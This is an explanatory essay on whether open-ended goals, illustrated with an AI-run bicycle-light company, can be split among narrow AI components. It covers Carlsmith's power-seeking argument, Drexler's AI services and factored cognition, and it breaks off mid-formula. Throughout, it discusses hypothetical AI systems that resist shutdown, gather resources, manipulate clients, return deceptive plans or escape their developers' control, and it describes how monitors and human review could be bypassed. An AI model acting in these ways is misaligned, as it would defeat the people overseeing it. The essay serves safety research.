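# Decomposing open-ended goals into subtasks that need no global strategic model

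## The argument for strategic awareness and the reply from decomposition

Decomposition means dividing a goal into subtasks and combining their results into an answer or a course of action. Firms and laboratories work this way, and so do many AI systems, in which one program splits up a job and other programs do the pieces. In the debate over catastrophic risk from AI, some argue that a system able to run a business or a research program would have to understand power, including its own, and that this understanding might give it reasons to resist the people in charge of it. A common reply is that decomposition makes such a system unnecessary, because many narrow components could do the work together and none of them would need that understanding.

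The dispute is about open-ended goals, meaning aims with no fixed list of steps and no natural stopping point. A bounded task, such as translating one document, has a stated output and limited time and resources. For example, the owners of a company that makes bicycle lights might put an AI system in charge of management and tell it to raise the company's profit over five years. The system would have to get lights designed, buy parts, set prices, sell to shops, and deal with the regulators who decide which lights are legal on the road. Each of those areas contains many bounded tasks, such as drawing a bracket or comparing three quotes for batteries. The owners' instruction is open-ended because it comes with no list of steps and no amount of profit completes it.

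### What strategic awareness is

Most of the argument's terms come from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or business strategy, and that have two further properties.

A system plans agentically if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also qualifies, but a program that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it chose that text to bring about some outcome.

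The other property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system has models that would let it answer about as well as a human could, and it plans with those models. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A text predictor like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could in principle know enough to answer both questions and still lack strategic awareness if it didn't use that knowledge to plan. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees.

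The requirement that a system use its strategic knowledge matters more now than it did in 2021. Carlsmith observed then that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Current chatbots can write a sensible paragraph on what an AI system would gain from more computing power. A component built from such a model has this broad knowledge even if its job is narrow, so the open question is usually how it uses that knowledge.

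Strategic awareness consists in having a strategic model, which covers resources, rivals, overseers and the system's own position. An older entry on the same idea, Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, says the system must know at least that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that events in a complicated outside world bear on its goals. The entry treats this knowledge as a threshold. Once a goal-directed system knows that it will take no more actions after a shutdown, it will by default consider how to prevent one.

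### The argument in five steps

Applied to the bicycle-light company, the argument runs as follows.

1. People want AI systems to pursue open-ended goals in the real world, and raising a company's profit over five years is a typical one.
2. Pursuing such a goal well takes planning. The system cannot try every price and every supplier and keep the best, so it needs a model of which actions lead to which results.
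3. The results depend on other people and on who controls money, equipment and permissions. A model good enough to plan with therefore has to represent rivals, suppliers, regulators and owners, and what each of them can do.
4. The results also depend on the system itself. Its plans will go better if it knows what it can do, what it may spend and whose approval it needs.
5. A system that is good at the job will therefore plan with a model that represents what more power would bring it and what it would lose if somebody switched it off.

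The step from modeling other people to modeling oneself needs the most support, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers some. It starts from the premise that doing well across many real-world tasks takes knowledge of the wider world, then gives reasons why training would also reward self-knowledge. A model that knows what it knows can state its confidence accurately, one that understands what people want from AI systems follows requests better, and one that understands its own abilities chooses better between courses of action. The paper also reports that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. However, this result shows only that the model had such knowledge when prompted, while the paper's concern is that models will use it unprompted.

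Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates general information about the world from "self-locating" information, which is about the model's own place in it. A robot butler would need a lot of self-locating information: where its body is, so it doesn't knock over the plants; what time it is, so it can keep appointments; and which tasks it can't do. An assistant that works through a user's computer would need much of the same. Carlsmith concedes that writing code may not require it.

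Managing a company looks more like the assistant's job than the coder's. But the butler example gives the argument less support than it needs, because knowing where your arm is is far from knowing what would happen if you refused to be switched off. The bicycle-light system comes closer. It has to know which accounts it can draw on and which decisions need an owner's signature, so it could easily infer what it could do with a larger account and fewer signatures. But it could do a good deal of competent management without ever making that inference.

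Carlsmith's own claim, which is more careful than the five steps, is that planning and strategic awareness are very useful for such jobs, so developers will have strong incentives to build systems with both. Carlsmith thinks arguments of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so an AI will need the ability too" have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little big-picture grasp of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. There are two other reasons to expect strategically aware planners, and neither assumes that the jobs require them. The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it, and strategic awareness may emerge in a sophisticated system that nobody designed to have it. Still, Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if such systems proved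 not to be uniquely useful. Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build them, if doing so becomes feasible. The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that many tasks don't need the combination of planning and strategic awareness.

The fifth step also does not imply that the system will seek power. In a later essay on when AI systems would do so, Carlsmith adds that the system must consider plans that involve seizing power, care about outcomes far enough ahead to use that power, and judge such a plan better than its best alternative. An employee may understand how embezzlement works and never think of embezzling. However, a five-year goal does supply the long horizon, and one of the essay's examples is helping a company grow over five years.

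### The reply

The five steps move from what a job demands to what a single system must contain. The reply from decomposition questions that inference. A person who buys batteries for a lighting company needs to know about batteries, but can leave the company's rivals and its owners' moods to others. Perhaps components with similarly narrow knowledge could do the whole job.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the best-known version. It describes a world of AI services, systems that each deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In Rohin Shah's summary of the report on LessWrong, the services can together perform any task, so the collection is generally intelligent. But a service working on a bounded task has no use for long-term planning, so it lacks the usual reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Shah notes that these reasons return if the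 resources would help with the task before its limit runs out.

Some statements of the argument set this possibility aside instead of answering it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes a scenario in which a company trains a single "scientist model" on a wide range of tasks. The scenario explicitly leaves out separate models specialized from the ground up, as in Drexler's proposal. Cotra expects more specialization and division of labor than the scenario contains, but thinks the argument would broadly carry over. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately. This is plausible if one system does all the strategy, but much less obvious if forty components each do a little.

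A later form of the reply divides agency itself into parts. *Decomposing agency: capabilities without desires* lists these as goals, the ability to carry out plans, situational awareness and the ability to plan, and notes that human institutions already separate them. Management consultants, for instance, can plan for a client's goal. The bicycle-light company could similarly buy its situational awareness as a monthly report on rivals and regulators. But whatever does the planning would then read the report, so the strategic model may have been supplied from outside rather than removed.

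Carlsmith grants that highly specialized systems may have less need for planning and strategic awareness, though how much of either they would exhibit in combination is a separate question. Specialization also has a drawback, since three assistants for email, scheduling and travel are harder to coordinate than one assistant who does everything.

### World knowledge, a global plan and a strategic model

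Critics have challenged this reply on coordination. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), objected that combining many bounded modules to do well at new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. Defenders of AI services answer that broad understanding is compatible with a bounded service, citing Drexler's example of language translation. Both sides can be right, because "understanding" has at least three meanings here.

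Broad world knowledge is knowledge of how things in general work. A service that translates a Taiwanese supplier's contract into English needs a lot of it, including some contract law and the vocabulary of circuit boards, but it does not need to know why the company wants the contract or what will happen to the translation.

That further picture of how all the subtasks serve the goal is a global plan. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that produces a financial report. An orchestrating agent sends one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third to run code that looks for trends. The orchestrator then writes up the results. It has a global plan because it represents what each subtask is for, but the plan need not represent what the orchestrator could do with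 more computing power or who could shut it down.

A strategic model does represent such things. For the bicycle-light company, it would include that a rival will match a price cut, that a second battery supplier would end the company's dependence on the first, that the owners review the system's work every quarter and can replace it, and that a larger budget would make new plans possible.

Confusing broad world knowledge, knowledge of the overall plan, and a strategic model produces bad arguments on both sides. Ngo's objection, if correct, shows only that whatever combines the modules has broad world knowledge, which is not enough for a strategic model. Similarly, a defender of decomposition can't establish that no worker (a component that performs one subtask) has a strategic model by showing that no worker knows the five-year plan. A worker that negotiates with regulators may have a very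 good picture of who can stop whom while knowing nothing about the plan for bicycle lights.

The company's power is also different from the AI system's power. Pricing a light against a competitor requires a model of the company's position in the market, whereas Carlsmith's test questions are about the system that answers them. The two kinds of power are easy to separate in a component that only sets prices. They are harder to separate in a system that manages the whole company, because the company's computing budget is also the system's own budget, and an owner who loses patience with the management is losing patience with the system.

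### Where a strategic model could sit

In a decomposed bicycle-light company, a strategic model could be in a worker or in the coordinator. Among the workers, the component that deals with regulators is the most likely to contain one, sales and pricing are considerably less likely, and design is the least likely. The coordinator is the component or person that divides the goal, assigns the subtasks, combines the results and revises the plan. When the company can afford either a new product or a cheaper factory, but not both, the coordinator has to choose.

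Or it could sit in the whole system, meaning the workers, the coordinator, their shared records and the rules that connect them. Suppose the sales component keeps notes on which shops depend on the company, the regulatory component on which officials can delay a product, and the finance component on what makes the owners cut a budget. If a fixed rule feeds all these notes into the next quarter's decisions, the company may act on a picture of its own power that no component has ever held. Tomašev and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that groups of AI agents, like corporations, may have representations and motivations distinct from those of their members. Carlsmith's definitions also do not rule out a planner made of many interacting parts, none of which plans agentically, and the 2021 report sketches a modular chief executive along these lines.

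The argument for strategic awareness succeeds if any worker, the coordinator or the system as a whole plans with a strategic model, because something in the company then meets the definition. The reply from decomposition has to show that none of them does.

It also cannot do so one location at a time, because changes that empty one location tend to fill another. Suppose the designers are uneasy about the regulatory component and restrict it to filling in forms. The coordinator then has to decide which concession to offer when a regulator objects to a new light. If the designers then reduce the coordinator to a fixed rule for passing messages, whether the concession gets made depends on how the components' notes combine.

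The designers could instead replace the coordinator with a human manager. The manager would then hold the strategic model, and Carlsmith does not count a system with significant human parts as an AI agent. This may well be the safest way to run the company. But it differs from the original reply that narrow components could do the job between them, and it works only as long as the owners are willing to wait for a human to decide. Carlsmith expects that as AI systems get faster and more sophisticated, competition will push firms to automate the manager's part too.

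## Comprehensive AI services: a firm or laboratory run by bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* is still the fullest description of a company or laboratory made of narrow components. Drexler calls the proposal comprehensive AI services. The services can cover every task people want done because some of them build new services when no existing one fits. Most earlier writing on advanced AI pictured a single agent that improves itself and then acts on the world. Drexler claims that people could have everything useful such an agent would offer without building one.

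### What makes a service bounded

Each service produces a limited result with limited resources and time, so it has nothing to gain from power that would outlast its task. For example, a translation service's task ends when it returns the translated text.

Drexler also argues that training can produce such a system. If developers score a system on how little computation it uses as well as on the quality of its work, training removes whatever the task doesn't need. A component under heavy pressure to be fast and use little computation should therefore have no capacity left over for plotting. Developers could even price computation above its market cost to remove planning that the task doesn't call for. Drexler thinks stronger optimization makes systems with open-ended objectives more dangerous, but that this is mostly untrue of systems with bounded ones.

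Developers can also control what passes into and out of a component. They can withhold information from it and clear its memory after each job so that it builds up no history.

But some ordinary business tasks fall under the exception Shah noted for resources that help before a task's limit runs out. Suppose the bicycle-light company asks a service to get the lowest battery price it can by the end of the quarter. In three months, the service could make a small supplier dependent on the company's orders and then force it to lower its price.

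### Services that build services

A fixed catalogue of services couldn't run a company for long, because new kinds of work keep turning up. A general agent would learn the new work itself, but in Drexler's proposal other services develop a system to do it. They interpret the request, suggest an implementation, ask for clarification, build and test the system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. If the bicycle-light company starts selling in Japan, these development services could produce a component that checks lights against Japanese rules. The checker would contain no machinery for building AI systems, and its developers could test it thoroughly before anyone relied on it.

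Drexler explains rapid AI progress the same way. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Better algorithms then go into the next generation of research services, which find even better ones, so improvement compounds without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler therefore concludes that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI) offer no compelling value. He argues that automated research improves AI without a self-improving agent, and that a system able to supply any service on request leaves little for an agent to add. These arguments answer the two usual reasons for expecting AGI agents, which are that self-improving AI will produce them almost unavoidably and that they would be too useful to resist. No single service needs every competence. The owners of the lighting company want lights designed and sold, and they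 gain nothing by having one opaque system do both. They would lose the ability to test components separately, set them to compete with each other, or assign them to find faults in each other's work.

A comprehensive set of services would include building agents, and Drexler expects somebody to use that service unless others actively prevent it. Drexler also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He claims only that agents are optional products and that the work can be done without them.

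Even this claim depends on how well the pieces work together. Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* notes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end came to outperform systems that engineers had assembled from parts. Shah therefore expects services to arrive first and a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody can build one. Drexler responds that a broad capability isn't one end-to-end task. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other from day to day, so a system that did both would have to reproduce the division of labor internally, where nobody could see it. This is plausible for chemistry and customer relations but less so for pricing and sales, which constantly affect each other.

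### How services would design a product

Drexler works through engineering design in detail because it looks like a hard case. A useful design system has to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, and these abilities are the ones that worry people about advanced AI. Drexler divides the work into stages, which would run as follows if the lighting company wanted a new rear light.

1. A conversational interface receives what a person says, along with any sketches, gestures or references to earlier products. It returns an informal description of the concept, for example a rear light that commuters don't have to remember to charge.
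2. A translation stage receives the informal description and returns formal specifications, with objectives, constraints and a general approach. It also translates in the other direction, so the person can see that "don't have to remember to charge" has become six months of battery life at an hour a day, and can correct it.
3. The core of the system receives the specifications and returns scored designs. It generates a candidate, simulates it, scores it and tries again. The constraints include ones that nobody thought to state, such as that the light must not burn the rider.
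4. A shared library receives abstracted versions of new designs, indexes them, and returns them when a later job could reuse them.
5. Screening services receive the best candidates, compare them with competing designs and report their risks. People choose what to build. Experience with the finished product then informs later designs.

A separate set of services develops and upgrades the design system itself.

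Drexler argues that no component here has the task of optimizing its own structure or the state of the world, because developers select each one for something else. They select research services for producing good tools and development services for producing components that perform well in use. The design components have to produce good designs with few resources, so effort spent on anything else counts against them. When the core searches for a light with six months of battery life, it searches only among lights, and searching harder doesn't change that.

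This works because the candidates are lights. If the specification called instead for a five-year plan to maximize the company's profit, the same core would generate business plans, simulate them and score them. A decent simulation would have to predict what rivals, regulators and owners would do, and some plans would score well because they made the company very hard to oppose. The core would be as bounded as before, since it would still receive a specification and return a list of candidates, but it would now contain a strategic model. Drexler presents design engineering as a concrete example of planning tasks in general, but it is a poor guide to whether other planning tasks need a strategic model.

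What stands between such a plan and the world is the person who chooses. Drexler has a specific proposal for stopping an advisory system from manipulating that person. Let *p* be the probability that the client follows a piece of advice, *V* the expected value of the result if the client follows it, and *V*₀ the expected value if the client doesn't. A system scored on results will maximize

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀.

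Whenever *V* is larger than *V*₀, the system can raise its score by raising *p*, which it might do by flattering the client or playing down the risks. Drexler proposes that developers score the system on *V* alone, the value of the result if the client follows the advice. The score then no longer depends on *p*, so the system gains nothing from persuading the client.

Drexler concedes that competition may favor appealing advice anyway, as it already does in news. The rule also doesn't restrict the content of a plan. A plan to corner the market in bicycle lights may have a very high *V*, and it would go to the top of the list with an honest description. Drexler relies on the quality of the options and their accompanying assessments to catch such plans.

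### Curing cancer without an agent that wants to

Drexler's other extended case, medical research, responds to an example in an early draft of Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. In the example, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on. The example suggests that anyone assigning so broad a task must first work out how to tell the system everything else people care about.

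Drexler replies that cancer research isn't a single task and that developers would have no reason to treat it as one. Even one new diagnostic test requires separate skills in developing the concept, running experiments and analyzing data. Drexler lists the roles involved without putting them in sequence, but a project would go roughly like this. Services that model biological systems take data about a tumor and suggest a possible mechanism. Services that develop techniques use that mechanism to propose a way of testing it. Project-management services assess competing proposals on their technical merits and their costs and benefits to people. Experimental services carry out the approved proposals, and reviewers and competitors check the results. A treatment that passes these stages goes to physicians and patients, with regulators and legislatures overseeing the process.

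Humans keep control of investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and institutional rules often already require it. AI tools would help them exercise that control. One could describe each proposal's expected consequences for people, and another could predict which parts people would object to, so that reviewers can check those parts first.

No component in this chain has curing cancer as its objective, so none has a reason to kidnap people to find a cure. Drexler also says developers would not need a formal definition of human welfare. Translation systems work well, although nobody has a formal definition of a good translation either.

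Strategy could come back in through the assessment of proposals. Drexler expects AI to automate managerial tasks as well as technical ones, and dividing a budget among twenty approaches to pancreatic cancer is a managerial task with effects that last for decades. To predict which approach will succeed, an assessor has to consider which regulator might stall it and which funder might pull out. An assessor that did this well would have at least part of a strategic model, covering the laboratory's situation even if it didn't cover the assessor's own. Drexler accepts that some configurations of services would be unsafe and relies on continuing safety research to identify them.

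### Matching tasks to services

A system with thousands of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggests using position in a learned space, a technique already common in 2019. A neural network can represent an item as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. Training places similar items close together. Drexler proposes training the representations of tasks and services jointly, so that each task lies near the services that would do it well.

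A usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*, it is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|).

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and in a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for almost any two vectors picked at random. A request to compare battery quotes would have a vector that encodes the kind of work, the subject, the form of the answer and constraints such as speed. The system would find the services whose vectors are most similar and pass the request to one of them. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this method to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

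Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover the space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. A new task may fall into a gap. Fallback services would then train a new component on request, which cover a lot of ground but are slow and use a lot of resources the first time. Research systems that look for new architectures and training methods would back up those services. The arrangement also helps with monitoring, because overseers could see which services a system calls on. If a system for organizing food production started using services for making neurotoxins, somebody should get a warning.

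Matching finds a provider for a task someone has already requested, but it doesn't determine which tasks are worth doing. The lighting company's request for battery quotes has a position in the task space, but looking up that position won't establish whether the company should drop batteries and make lights that run off the wheel. A manager could submit the request "decide what we should make next year", and the lookup would return a strategy service. That service would then need information about rivals, budgets and the owners' patience. Drexler expects high-level services to work by delegating to narrower ones, so the hard part of decomposition, deciding what the subtasks should be, happens inside the broadest services. The task-space model doesn't cover how they would do it.

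### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

The safety argument for services depends on their short horizons, which training would enforce, according to Shah's summary. A component that spent some of its effort looking for strange long-term plans, such as escaping its developers' control, would usually find nothing that helped with its task in the time available. Training would therefore favor components that spent that effort on the task.

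Drexler relies on components learning only during development and, once in use, doing only what they have learned. But Shah points out that the systems people worry about may go on learning or planning while in use, for instance by keeping notes in an external memory. Selection during development can't remove a plan that a component forms later.

Wei Dai, who has written several essays on AI safety, raised a more serious objection in the discussion below the summary. Wei Dai imagined someone requesting a plan to cure cancer from a bounded planning service, and asked why the bound would stop the service from returning a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. A human reviewer could reject the plan, but someone in a hurry could skip the review and send plans straight to whatever carries them out.

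Shah accepted the correction and wrote that the drive for resources and self-protection could still appear, but as part of the plan rather than as a goal of the service that produced it. Shah thought this would be easier to deal with, partly because people can inspect a written plan and can ask for one based on a sensible rather than literal reading of their request. Shah admitted, however, that it was hard to say exactly why the difference mattered so much.

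The argument from bounded tasks gives a good reason to think that a planning service won't seek power for itself, but no reason to think that it lacks a strategic model or that its plans won't involve gaining power for whoever asked. Drexler makes a similar point in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Acquiring resources and guarding against threats would interfere with a bounded service's work, but organizations or AI agents that employ such services would naturally pursue those goals. The bicycle-light company, for example, tries to survive and grow whether or not any of its component services do.

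### The proposal after language models

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper. Several of the report's expectations have held up. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), a retrospective on two years of essays, Drexler observes that systems with many components now dominate and that organizing them has become a central problem. The lighting company's owners could now buy something like the arrangement Drexler described.

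AI has also taken over more and more of AI research, as Drexler predicted, though by a different route. The examples in 2019 were specialized tools that searched for better network designs or training settings. By 2023, Drexler pointed to language models that generated training data for other language models and gave feedback on their outputs. AI research has become much more automated since then.

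*Reframing Superintelligence* relies heavily on the expectation that the components would be specialized, which has failed. It describes an efficient translation system as one that could never plan a route for a vehicle, and says of training one system across the whole range of human knowledge that "it is difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean". Today a single model can translate, plan routes and write code. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written more than four years after the report, identifies foundation models (large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses) as the main gap. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, but acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

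The failure damages one of Drexler's two arguments for the safety of a service. According to the argument from training, pressure for efficiency would remove every ability the task didn't need. In practice it is cheaper to build one general model and use it for everything, so the component that compares battery quotes can also discuss how to take over a company. The argument from the task still holds because comparing quotes gives the component no use for that ability. The component's narrowness now has to come mostly from its role: the prompt, the inputs, the permitted actions and the time limit.

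Drexler's open agency model rebuilds the proposal as an organization of roles, any of which a large general model could fill. Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". People supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models return different plans, most of which nobody will use. Other models criticize and compare the plans to help people choose one. Task agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors report results that lead to revisions. Drexler intends this for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

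Drexler summed up the change in a June 2025 subtitle in the essay series *AI Prospects*: "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". The 2026 retrospective makes the same case with a human example. A Moon landing succeeded even though no one person understood all of it and no unified agent controlled it. The retrospective also acknowledges that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. Drexler argues that developers can choose not to build such systems, however capable the parts become.

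The reply from decomposition requires that no component would have to understand power, but the open agency model supports only a weaker claim about strategic models. Its planners produce better plans when they have better models of the world, and a planner for a lighting company could hardly do well without a model of rivals, regulators and owners. The critics need much the same knowledge to find the faults in its plans. Drexler separates this knowledge from the lasting goal. A planner has a strategic model only while it writes a plan, and the aim of raising profit over five years stays with the people who wrote the prompt.

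People may not keep to this separation for long. By 2023 Drexler thought that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had supposed in the report, and that somebody would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. An open agency is also easy to turn into a general agent. An owner who finds it tedious to choose between plans can have the best-scoring plan go ahead automatically and use the monitors' reports to prompt the next one.

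## Factored cognition: splitting a problem among workers who each see one piece

Drexler's open agency model lets a capable generalist fill each role and relies on the role to keep the generalist's work narrow. Factored cognition makes the roles much narrower by splitting a hard problem into small pieces and giving each to a person or machine that sees little else. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a nonprofit that was testing the idea by 2018, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". If a company could run on such contributions, few of its workers would need a global plan, let alone a strategic model.

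### The procedure

Suppose the owners of the bicycle-light company ask whether to start selling in Japan next year. The procedure would run like this.

1. A worker receives the question and a fixed amount of time.
2. If the worker can answer in that time, it does. If not, it writes subquestions, such as what Japanese law requires of a rear light and what rival lights cost in Tokyo shops.
3. Each subquestion goes to a new worker, who sees the subquestion but not the question behind it. The new worker follows the same procedure and may write subquestions of its own.
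4. Answers go back to whoever asked. The asker combines them or asks something further, then passes its own answer up.
5. The first worker uses the answers it has received to answer the owners.

The questions form a tree with the owners' question at the root. Ought uses a thought experiment to illustrate how much such a tree could do. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, and each of those to another 100, about a million copies contribute. Together they do almost 29 years of thinking, though each works for at most 15 minutes.

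The subquestions have to be self-contained. Someone who has never heard of the company can find out what lights cost in Tokyo, but can't answer "is our price too high?" *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a report on one of Ought's experiments, sets a strict standard. Someone solving one piece of a hard physics problem should not need to have seen the problem, or even to know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork rarely meets this standard, because team members usually know what they are working on.

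### Iterated amplification and HCH

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed trees of this kind as a way to train AI. Developers can train a system to imitate what a person does in a few minutes, but they want systems that can do more than any person can. Christiano's answer, iterated amplification, alternates between two operations. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of many copies of the current system. In distillation, developers train a new system to give the answers that this team would give, but without consulting anyone. If *H* is the person and *A*ₙ is the system after *n* rounds, then

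*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ)).

Each round gives the person better assistants. If distillation lost nothing, every round would add another level to the tree that the system imitates.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the tree with no limit on its depth. The acronym contains itself because each human can ask questions of further copies of the whole tree. Nobody could build it with real people, but it describes what the training is supposed to approximate with models that answer as a person would.

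Small contexts matter to this plan partly because developers can collect many samples of what people do in ten minutes, but very few of what they do in ten years. Small contexts were also meant to make the work checkable. A person can look at one question, the answers that came back and the conclusion a worker drew from them, and judge whether the conclusion follows. If every such step is sound, the answer at the root should be sound too, even if it rests on more work than anybody could read.

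Commenters on the relay report disagreed about how good the workers had to be. Some thought the plan needed a worker with good values, which the tree would make more powerful while preserving those values. Others thought a worker only had to be cheap and honest, meaning that it puts all its effort into the question it received and writes its messages in plain English that an operator can read.

Neither version tries to keep strategic knowledge out of the system. A tree working on the five-year profit goal would assemble a strategic model for whoever is at the root, much as a planner in Drexler's open agency would. The advantage of small contexts is that the reasoning would take place in messages that people can inspect.

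Ought set out to test the separate question of whether a tree of workers could do the job at all. If splitting problems reduces a system's ability too much, developers will have strong incentives to train their systems some other way.

### Ought's tests with people

From September to November 2018, Ought had people work on programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed code and notes to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the players solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

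One player later recalled sometimes being handed a ten-page document full of earlier players' attempts, with no clear next step, and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job. For one puzzle about prime numbers, an earlier player had noted that the solution needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

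The newcomer who wrote the primality test could do so without understanding the whole puzzle, but whoever realized that the solution needed a primality test had already understood much of it. In a relay, this person also had only ten minutes to read the notes, understand the puzzle and find a good place to split it.

The organizer drew few conclusions, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software. A relay is also weak evidence about how well a tree of subquestions would work. Ought (2018) describes the relay as a short exploratory project without the recursive structure of questions and answers that Ought's main web application, Mosaic, enforced.

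By 2020 Ought had turned from producing answers to checking them. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

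Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 55% with other reasonable cutoffs. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

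One mistake involved the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review make this clear, including one that a character is a college graduate, but they were hard to condense into a short quotation. A judge who saw only the quotations therefore had good reason to accept a claim that anyone who had read the review would have rejected.

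### Summaries of books that no worker had read

OpenAI tried the method on a larger scale with models as the workers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages for it to summarize. The program then joined the summaries in groups of about a dozen for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary remained.

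People who had not read the book trained the model by writing their own summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. Christiano, who helped manage the project, was attracted to the method because it didn't require these people to read the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

Later passages made little sense without what had come before, so the program gave workers as many earlier summaries as would fit alongside their passages. These summaries formed a shared record that workers read and added to, and the workers did better with it.

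Wu and colleagues tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, with two people reading each book. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the individual subtasks that went into them, because errors accumulated from level to level.

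Some errors came directly from the split. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the worker saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The summaries also tended to read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues expected trouble with mystery novels, where an early detail may turn out to matter only at the end.

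Their most troubling case is a feeling that builds up over a whole book. If the signs of resentment between two characters are all small, each chapter summary can reasonably leave them out, and the book summary will then miss a main theme. No worker has made a mistake that a checker could find. A company could lose a customer the same way if a late delivery, a curt email and a smaller order than usual each looked trivial to the worker who dealt with it.

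### MAKER: a million steps without an error

Splitting a problem works better when someone already knows where to split it. EleutherAI, a research collective, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. On the simplest ones, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. On expressions with three levels of nesting, it got 17% right in steps and under 2% directly.

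*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Even a very low error rate per move makes a mistake almost certain if the solution is long enough. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more.

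MAKER assigns each worker one move. A worker is a single call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The next worker receives that move and position, but no earlier history.

#### How the voting works

Several workers attempt each move independently. MAKER counts their answers as votes and keeps sampling until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. Suppose each vote is correct with probability *p*, and that every incorrect vote names the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the correct answer wins is then

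*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

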